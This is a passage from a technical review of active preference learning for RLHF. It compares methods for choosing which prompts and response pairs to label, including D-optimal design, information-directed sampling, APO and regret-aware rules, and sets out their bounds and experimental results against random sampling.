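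Greedy sampling works because the penalty forces the model to explore. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every policy the learner could estimate to be optimal gives each response at least exp(−1/β) times its reference probability. At β = 1, that is 37%, so the learner keeps sampling responses whose estimated rewards are currently low.

The bound has an extra factor of exp(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 but about 5 × 10²¹ at β = 0.02. The result therefore doesn't contradict Li and Yan, whose bad examples are worst when the penalty is weak. Wu and colleagues' simulations used six actions and β = 1, where there is plenty of forced exploration. Greedy and optimistic learners improved at similar rates, though the greedy learner had slightly higher cumulative regret. This supports the theory under a strong penalty, but the risk is at the much smaller values of β that developers use.

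### Sampling for good policies, selecting for parameters

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues combine both aims by using random draws to generate comparisons and *D-optimal design* to choose among them. They assume that a trajectory's return is a weighted sum ⟨θ, φ⟩ of known features φ. For a language model, φ could be the network's internal representation of a prompt and response.

Their basic algorithm, which appeared in the discussion of planner error, has two versions. For low regret throughout training, it draws a reward vector from a normal distribution centered on the current estimate, so the resulting policies are usually promising. For a good final policy, it centers the distribution on zero instead. The draws then depend only on what remains uncertain, and the policies can be poor throughout training. The theorems bound cumulative regret in the first case and the final policy's regret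 in the second:

cumulative regret: about √(κ d³ T)

final regret: about √(κ d³ / T)

These leave out constants and logarithms. Here d is the number of features, and κ now measures how uninformative answers become when one option is much better than the other. If returns can differ by up to 5 points, κ is about 150.

The improved algorithm collects many pairs of trajectories before asking anyone to compare them. In each pair, one trajectory comes from the best policy for a newly drawn reward, and the other from the best policy for the latest reward estimate. This step focuses the comparisons on good policies, because both trajectories come from policies that are best or nearly best for some plausible reward.

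D-optimal design then chooses which pairs to show. Let x be the difference in features between the two trajectories, and let V be a matrix that starts as a multiple of the identity and gains xxᵀ for each comparison. The plausible values of θ form an ellipsoid, whose volume shrinks as the determinant of V grows. A comparison changes the determinant by

det(V + xxᵀ) = det(V) × (1 + xᵀV⁻¹x)

so the learner picks the pair with the largest xᵀV⁻¹x, adds its term to V, and repeats. In the Gaussian case, this is the same as reward information gain, with V⁻¹ in place of Σ/σ². It aims at the parameters and takes no account of whether they affect the best policy.

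On the food map, these two steps would work well together. The drawn rewards produce only the apple route and the corn route, so every pair of different routes has the same x apart from its sign, and the learner cannot waste a question on the cherry or the pear. But if the plausible policies differed in many features, D-optimal design could lead the learner to ask about a feature that is very uncertain but matters little. The matrix also treats every answer as equally informative, so the learner can choose a comparison whose answer it could predict.

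The learner collects pairs until the determinant has grown by a chosen factor, 1 + C, then sends out its questions together so that several people can answer at once. With 10 features, C = 1 and typical values for the other constants, 10,000 rounds need at most about 150 batches. Batching increases the regret bound only by a factor of √(1 + C). The learner also stops sending questions once the selected comparisons have raised the determinant as much as questions about every pair would have. There is no theorem on how many questions this saves, and in the worst case any algorithm with regret of order √T needs a number of questions proportional to T.

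In the experiments, the learner had to balance a pole on a simulated cart, and the task's true reward determined the answers to its comparisons. Over 10 runs, the basic algorithm, the batched version and the batched version with D-optimal design all performed about as well as training on the true reward. The version with D-optimal design performed best and used far fewer comparisons. The batched version without D-optimal design generated trajectories in the same way, so the reduction probably came from the parameter-directed step.

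Balancing a pole on a cart is a much simpler task than training a language model. Liu and colleagues list d = 4,096 features for the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA. With that many features, it would take roughly 70 billion comparisons for the final-regret bound to fall to one point, even with κ and the constants set to 1. Learners may do much better in practice than such bounds, but only tests with language models can show this.

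### Adding a bonus for information

Information-directed sampling gives the learner a reason to try a policy even when its expected reward is lower. Qi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling*, choose the policy that maximizes

E[return of π] + (λ/2) × I(χ; data from running π)

where χ is whatever the learner wants to know and λ sets the price of information. The learner then asks a person to compare a trajectory from this policy with one from a fixed baseline policy. It needs a posterior over the whole environment, including how actions change the state, although for single responses to a prompt only the reward matters.

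Setting χ to the entire environment would reward the learner for learning irrelevant details. Qi and colleagues therefore replace it with a *surrogate environment*. They divide the possible environments into K groups such that, within a group, a policy that is optimal in one environment earns at most ε less in any other. The learner then seeks information about which group contains its environment.

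This construction is less selective than asking only what matters for behavior. It puts two environments in the same group only if their rewards and dynamics are close in every state and for every action. A large difference in the pear's value would separate two food maps even if no good route passed the pear. The target is therefore a coarser version of the whole environment, while the expected-return term steers the learner toward good policies.

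For episodes of H steps, Qi and colleagues prove that expected cumulative regret, averaged over the prior, is at most of order

√(H³ T log K)

with ε set to 1/T. The proof uses the fact that the learner can gain at most log K nats about which of the K groups is the right one. If regret is high only in rounds that supply a lot of information, total regret has to stay limited. For one-step decisions with d features, the bound is roughly √(dT), leaving aside the number of groups.

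The theorem requires the posterior to concentrate on the true environment as data accumulate. Comparisons of equally long trajectories can't be used to determine the reward's overall level, so the prior must already specify it. The fixed baseline also creates the risk in Li and Yan's second example, where a poor baseline loses nearly every comparison.

Finding the surrogate environment is hard, so Qi and colleagues also propose an approximation that standard reinforcement-learning algorithms can optimize. It adds a bonus to each state and action based on the learner's uncertainty about the reward and next state there. The bound keeps the same order if ε is small enough. However, the approximation scores a policy as if the learner would see the rewards directly, even though a person will say only which trajectory is better. This makes it a weak guide to which comparison to ask about, though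 it can still be used to explore an environment.

### Label savings in language-model training

In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), Dwaracherla and colleagues found that choosing response pairs by uncertainty could substantially improve a reward model. They updated the reward model but not the language model. An overlapping team at Google DeepMind, Asghari, Chute and colleagues, updated both in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), training a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts that included writing, coding and mathematics.

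For each prompt, the current language model generates 16 responses. A set of 100 small networks, which share the main reward model's internal features, predicts which response in each possible pair would be preferred. The learner queries the pair with the most uncertain prediction, and updates the reward model and the language model after every 64 answered queries.

In one example, the prompt is to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The rule's lowest-scoring pair is "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", which mean the same thing. Its highest-scoring pair is "positive" and "Neutral", which are different answers, so a preference between them shows which answer is better.

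The rule chooses comparisons to learn the whole reward, so with a fixed set of responses it could keep comparing C with D. Here the responses come from the current model, which produces fewer poor ones as it improves. This steers the questions by changing which responses are available to compare, as does QPA, the robot-learning method that asks only about recent behavior.

The model needed fewer than 20,000 answers to match one trained by a conventional method on 200,000. The conventional method collected all its comparisons from the original model before any training, so the tenfold reduction reflects both continual updating and the choice of pairs. In earlier systems that updated continually, performance tended to collapse after a while. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal.

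They also predict that their method would do as well with one million answers as the conventional method would with a billion, a 1,000-fold reduction. To get this figure, they fitted a simple curve to each method's results and extended the conventional method's curve to 5,000 times as many answers as they collected. A small error in the curve's shape could change the figure greatly.

A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, gave the answers and also judged the final responses. It had been trained on real human preferences. This is a fair test of how quickly a learner picks up a complicated set of preferences, but it doesn't show that people would prefer the resulting model by the same margin. The 100 networks also estimate uncertainty with the shared features held fixed, so, like the neural-network version of IDRL, they can miss uncertainty about the features.

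Melikidze and colleagues reached a different conclusion about which pairs to choose. They took responses from 30 publicly available models in 12 families and had a large language model judge each pair. They then trained reward models and language models on the resulting datasets. Averaged over four sets of prompts, DeltaUCB and double reversed Thompson sampling outperformed Infomax, double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB. The best datasets matched or beat those from older, non-adaptive methods while using as little as one-sixth of the labels.

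The rules that performed best favor pairs like A and C, where the learner can largely predict which response will be preferred. One possible reason is that the comparisons also serve as training examples. The main language-model tests used direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model and makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other. If two responses differ by 1 point, under the Bradley-Terry model the worse one is preferred 27% of the time, and those examples train the language model toward the worse response. At a difference of 4 points, this happens less than 2% of the time.

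The pool of responses may also matter. Responses from thirty models of very different quality form many pairs with a large quality gap, while 16 responses from one model form fewer. On the thirty-model pool, clearly unequal pairs were more useful than the uncertain pairs that Infomax picks. Asghari and colleagues did not test rules that favor unequal pairs, so this advantage may not hold when all the responses come from one model. Their rule also accounts for how two rewards vary together, which Infomax ignores, so it might have done better than Infomax on the thirty-model pool.

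## Choosing prompts, and whether active selection beats random sampling

Developers usually have more prompts than they can pay people to label, so a learner can choose which prompts to ask about as well as which responses to compare. The methods in the previous section saved labels without choosing prompts. Asghari and colleagues took their prompts in random order and requested one comparison for each, and Melikidze and colleagues used every prompt in their sets.

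Choosing a prompt is a separate decision because a label gives direct information about only one prompt and helps with others only through features they share. Suppose the reward is again a weighted sum ⟨θ, φ(x, a)⟩ of a language model's internal features. Let z be the difference in features between two responses to the same prompt, so the first response leads by ⟨θ, z⟩ points. If z is (1, 0) for two prompts, a label on either one helps with both. But if z is (0, 1) for the second prompt, and the learner's beliefs about the two weights are independent, no number of labels on the first will help with the second.

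### The prompt that random sampling misses

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, judge a learner by the prompt on which it does worst:

R = max over x of [ max over a of r(x, a) − r(x, π(x)) ]

Here π(x) is the single response that the learned reward ranks highest, with no penalty for moving away from a reference model.

They prove that choosing prompts uniformly at random can leave this regret high. In their example, each of N prompts has two responses, and the first is always better by the same amount. All but one have z = (1, 0), and the odd prompt has z = (−0.5, 0.87). With 10,000 prompts and 500 random labels, there is a 90% chance that the learner never asks about the odd prompt and that every label favors the first response. The best-fitting weights then lie entirely on the first feature. With these weights, the learner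 chooses correctly on 9,999 prompts but picks the worse response on the odd one, where it loses 9.2 points.

That matters if the odd prompt is, say, a rare medical emergency. But averaged over all prompts, the loss is less than 0.001 points. The theorem therefore shows that random sampling can fail on rare prompts, not that it does badly overall.

Active Preference Optimization (APO), the method that Das and colleagues propose, searches all prompts and response pairs for the largest value of

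√(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H = λI + Σ p(1 − p) zzᵀ

The sum runs over the comparisons so far, and p is the predicted probability that the person prefers the first response. The score is the learner's uncertainty about the lead. In the example, APO asks about the odd prompt within its first two questions, and two correct answers, one for each kind of prompt, are enough to rank the responses correctly for every prompt.

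An earlier method by Viraj Mehta and colleagues (2023) also chose prompts, but it picked the second response at random. Das and colleagues object that a random response nearly always loses, so labelers' answers provide little information. They prove that worst-prompt regret falls roughly as d√(κ/T) after T labels, where d is the number of features and κ again measures how uninformative lopsided comparisons are. In the example, κ is around 100 million, so the bound is too loose to be useful at 500 labels, even though the rule works well there. The main proof also assumes Bradley-Terry answers and a reward that is linear in known, fixed features.

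The first experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and a sentiment classifier that supplied preferences between continuations of film reviews. With 5% of the 5,000 available comparisons, APO produced a more accurate reward model than random selection did with 40%. A language model trained on the reward APO learned from 10% of the comparisons won 60% of the time against one trained on the best random-selection reward.

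The second experiment used gemma-2b and dialogues from Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. APO again won 60% of the time. However, Das and colleagues had built the training pool to make careful selection matter, raising the share of near-ties from about 43% to 56% and cutting the share of clear-cut pairs from 19% to 13%. The gain should be smaller with an ordinary pool.

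For speed, the experimental version dropped the p(1 − p) weights, which makes its score the same as the one in D-optimal design. It also scored the pool only once per batch and took the top-scoring comparisons together, so a batch could contain near-duplicates. APO was an early result, and by 2026 newer methods were using it as a baseline.

### Asking where the answer is still in doubt

APO's score depends on the width of the learner's confidence interval for one response's lead over the other, but not on where the interval lies. If the interval runs from 1 to 5 points for one pair and from −0.3 to 0.7 for another, APO asks about the first pair because its interval is four times as wide, although the better response in that pair is already clear. IDRL's first step has the same weakness when it leaves out the mean difference between two policies.

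Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, build on this point. Each of their prompts comes with two fixed responses, and the learner must identify the better one on every prompt, with probability at least 1 − δ, using as few labels as possible. If the learner knew the true weights θ*, it would divide its labels among the pairs in shares λ that minimize

max over z of √(zᵀH(λ)⁻¹z) / |⟨θ*, z⟩|

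where H(λ) adds up p(1 − p) zzᵀ over the pairs, weighted by their shares. The numerator is proportional to the error in the estimated lead, and the denominator is the size of the lead. A lead of 0.1 points must therefore be measured ten times as precisely as a lead of 1 point, which takes about 100 times as many labels if the pairs share no features. Without the denominator, this is G-optimal design, a standard criterion that treats wide and narrow leads alike.

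Since the learner does not know θ*, it works in rounds:

1. Ask a set of warm-up questions to get a first estimate.
2. Collect enough labels to bring the error in every unsettled lead below a threshold.
3. Drop the pairs whose estimated lead exceeds the threshold, halve the threshold, and return to step 2.
4. When no pairs remain, ask all the questions from steps 2 and 3 again and fit the final reward to the new answers.

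The last step doubles most of the labeling. It is necessary because the confidence intervals are valid only for questions chosen independently of the answers.

Zhao and Jun prove that this method ranks every pair correctly with the required probability. The leading term in the number of labels depends on how close the comparisons are. A lower bound shows that no equally reliable method could improve on that term by more than logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the largest lead. The other terms can be very large. For 100 pairs with 15 features, leads of up to 1 point and δ = 0.05, the warm-up formula alone requires more than six million labels, whereas Zhao and Jun used 75 in their test on a problem of this size.

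They also offer a simpler rule, which asks about the pair with the highest value of

half the width of the interval − |estimated lead|

In the example above, the first pair scores 2 − 3 = −1 and the second scores 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the learner asks about the second. A positive score measures how far the interval extends past zero on the wrong side, which is also the most the learner could plausibly lose on that prompt by trusting its current estimate. The rule therefore amounts to a maximum-regret rule for single prompts, although Zhao and Jun motivate it by correct classification.

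The two aims lead to different decisions about when to stop. Suppose there are 100 pairs with no shared features, 99 with a lead of 1 point and one with a lead of 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, APO needs 10,000 labels to settle every pair, and the simpler rule needs 200. But about half of those 200 go to the pair with the smaller lead, where the wrong choice loses only 0.1 points. A learner that accepts a loss of 0.1 points could stop once the highest score fell below 0.1.

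Zhao and Jun tested the simpler rule on the Anthropic data, using fixed features from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and averaging over 50 runs. Training on the comparisons it selected predicted held-out preferences more accurately than training on those selected by random sampling, APO, D-optimal design or two other rules. D-optimal design did well early but then stopped improving. A rule that selects only the comparisons with the smallest estimated leads started slowly and nearly caught up.

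A second test used each learned reward to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two large reward models evaluated the picks. On average, the new rule did better than all five alternatives at all three label budgets, though some confidence intervals included zero. Zhao and Jun did not train a language model on the rewards, and they describe the link between reward accuracy and the final model as an open question. Liu and colleagues note that designs of this kind rely on local approximations to the reward model, whose accuracy researchers have not fully studied when a deep network learns the features. Holding the features fixed also avoids this problem.

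### Does the order of the losers matter?

Zhao and Jun object that the regret Das and colleagues use measures only the worst prompt, and only the choice of the best response. A reward model that identifies the best of three responses has zero regret even if it puts the other two in the wrong order.

Whether this matters depends on how developers use the reward. Under a weak KL penalty, the optimal policy almost always gives the best response if its reward is higher by a clear margin, so swapping the order of the other two would change the policy very little.

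The ranking of responses below the best one matters when a system samples eight responses and returns the highest-scoring one. If the model produces its best response only 1% of the time, eight samples will miss it 92% of the time, and the ranking of the others determines what the user sees. Training can use that ranking too. Asghari and colleagues train their model on the second-best and second-worst of 16 sampled responses, as well as on the best and worst. The objection therefore applies to systems like these, but it is weaker for pairs of responses that the model would hardly ever produce, and a learner could still leave those out.

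### Filtering prompts by preference variance

A prompt can also be worth choosing because training on it changes the language model more. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, sample several responses to a prompt, use a reward model to predict the winner of each possible comparison, and calculate how much these predictions vary:

PVar(x) = average of (p − ½)²

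The result is 0 when all the responses are equally good and can reach 0.25. Two responses 3 points apart give 0.20. In the previous section, comparing responses C and D had the same variance because the learner's possible reward functions gave different winners. Here, a single reward function scores one response well above the other. Preference variance therefore doesn't measure what remains to be learned about the reward. Calculating it also requires a reward model before anyone labels the prompts.

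Guo and colleagues study direct preference optimization, which treats β log(π/π_ref) as the language model's implied reward. They prove that the training update from a prompt is at most a constant times PVar^(1/3), with the variance calculated from the implied reward. The proof assumes that both responses come from the current model and are equally likely to be labeled the winner, which isn't how real training pairs arise. When training starts, π equals π_ref, so every implied preference is 50% and the bound implies that no prompt can produce an update, yet training does make progress. The basic intuition still holds, because two equally good responses each win about half the time and their updates tend to cancel.

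The experiments are better evidence. Guo and colleagues trained two language models on the half of the prompts with the highest variance, a random half, or the half with the lowest variance. The table gives win rates on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, in percent, adjusted for response length.

| Model and prompts | Highest half | Random half | Lowest half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 36.2 | 34.9 | 34.8 |
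| Llama 3.1 8B, Chatbot Arena | 36.2 | 33.6 | 32.9 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 31.2 | 31.0 | 30.1 |
| Mistral 7B, Chatbot Arena | 32.5 | 29.1 | 28.2 |

The lead over random prompts ranges from 0.2 to 3.4 points, and each figure has a standard error of 1 to 2 points. Most of these differences would not be convincing alone, but they all favor the filtered prompts, as do those on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard. The same reward model chose both the prompts and the winning responses, so the test doesn't show how many human labels the filter would save.

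In another test, training on the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest variance gave a win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the full dataset. Guo and colleagues describe UltraFeedback's labels as human, but a language-model judge produced them. They report no result for a random 10%, so the gain could partly come from training on less data.

### A negative result for language models

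The most direct challenge to active selection comes from Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They trained four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, using direct preference optimization on responses from the current model. Either the learner picked its comparisons at random or it followed a two-stage rule:

1. Keep the prompts whose responses have the highest entropy under the current model.
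2. Among those prompts, pick the pairs with the largest difference in implied reward.

Oh and colleagues took prompts from UltraFeedback and from the harmlessness and helpfulness parts of the Anthropic dataset, using 10,000 examples for each setting. The judges that labeled the comparisons included DeBERTa, a weak reward model; Skywork, a stronger one; Beaver, which specializes in safety; and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5. The researchers measured how often each trained model beat its starting version according to the same judge, and how its accuracy changed on seven standard benchmarks. They ran each combination with three random seeds.

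The table averages their results over three models, except in the last row, which averages one model's results over three judges. Win rates are in percent and accuracy changes are in percentage points.

| Setting and judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | 83.5 | 96.9 | −9.7 | −1.1 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver | 67.1 | 74.6 | −3.6 | −0.3 |
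| Harmlessness, Skywork | 70.5 | 69.0 | +0.6 | −0.1 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | 79.7 | 70.0 | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| Helpfulness, DeBERTa | 92.7 | 86.9 | +1.4 | +1.7 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork | 75.0 | 68.3 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| UltraFeedback, DeBERTa | 77.4 | 56.4 | +1.1 | −2.1 |
| UltraFeedback, Skywork | 47.2 | 57.0 | −9.8 | −6.5 |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-5 family | 55.4 | 49.9 | +0.1 | 0.0 |

Random selection had the higher win rate in 17 of the 27 comparisons, and its average across all 27 was about 2 points higher. It had the higher win rate in all six comparisons with GPT-5 judges, by 3 to 19 points. On UltraFeedback with those judges, the model trained using active selection did about as well as its starting version.

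Active selection beat random selection by the most where some random-selection runs had collapsed. For Gemma-2B on harmlessness with the Beaver judge, random selection lowered benchmark accuracy by 9.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9, which is what one collapsed run out of three would produce. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may stabilize fragile training. However, some active-selection runs also collapsed on UltraFeedback, so it doesn't reliably prevent the problem.

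The collapses also show that a judge's win rate can be a poor measure of response quality. In one Gemma-2B run, the win rate rose above 70% while the average response shrank from 206 characters to zero.

Active selection took 181 seconds for each cycle of querying and updating, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. Computing time would matter less if people were giving the labels and active selection greatly reduced the number needed, but here it did not reduce that number at all.

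Oh and colleagues explain this by saying that modern models have already learned most of what they need, so nearly any comparison of their own responses gives a useful signal, and random selection provides variety without extra work. This is plausible, but the experiments don't test it, since they include no poorly prepared model or deliberately narrow set of responses.

The rule itself may be at fault. High entropy means the model could word its response in many ways, not that there is uncertainty about which wording is better. A request for a poem can score high even if all the poems are equally good, much as the jail cell attracted useless demonstrations. The formula also sums entropy over words, so it favors prompts with long responses. The second stage then picks the pair whose winner the model predicts most confidently, so the answer usually reveals little. Zhao and Jun's rule would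 tend to avoid such a pair.

Neither stage estimates uncertainty about the reward or checks whether an answer could change which response is best. The result is strong evidence against using this rule as a default for small models, but it leaves regret-aware selection untested. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one active selection rule and that much larger models might behave differently.

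### Why a similar preference succeeded elsewhere

Melikidze and colleagues also compared active selection with random pairs, using the same prompts for both. Their two best rules, DeltaUCB and double reversed Thompson sampling, beat random selection for training both reward models and language models. These rules favor pairs with large gaps in quality, as the second stage of Oh and colleagues' rule does.

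The results may differ because Melikidze and colleagues' thirty-model pool had a wider range of quality. They also estimated quality with a separate reward model that they updated on the labels, whereas Oh and colleagues used the language model's own implied reward, which may predict the judge's preferences poorly.

Melikidze and colleagues also tested DeltaQwen, which pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and assumes that the larger model's response is better. It worked well only with direct preference optimization. Because DeltaQwen needs no labels, its success there suggests that unequal pairs help partly as training examples.

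A better test would use Zhao and Jun's simpler rule in Oh and colleagues' training setup, with a reward model that estimates its uncertainty. Comparing the rule with random prompts, and separately with random response pairs, would show whether choosing the prompts or choosing the pairs helps.
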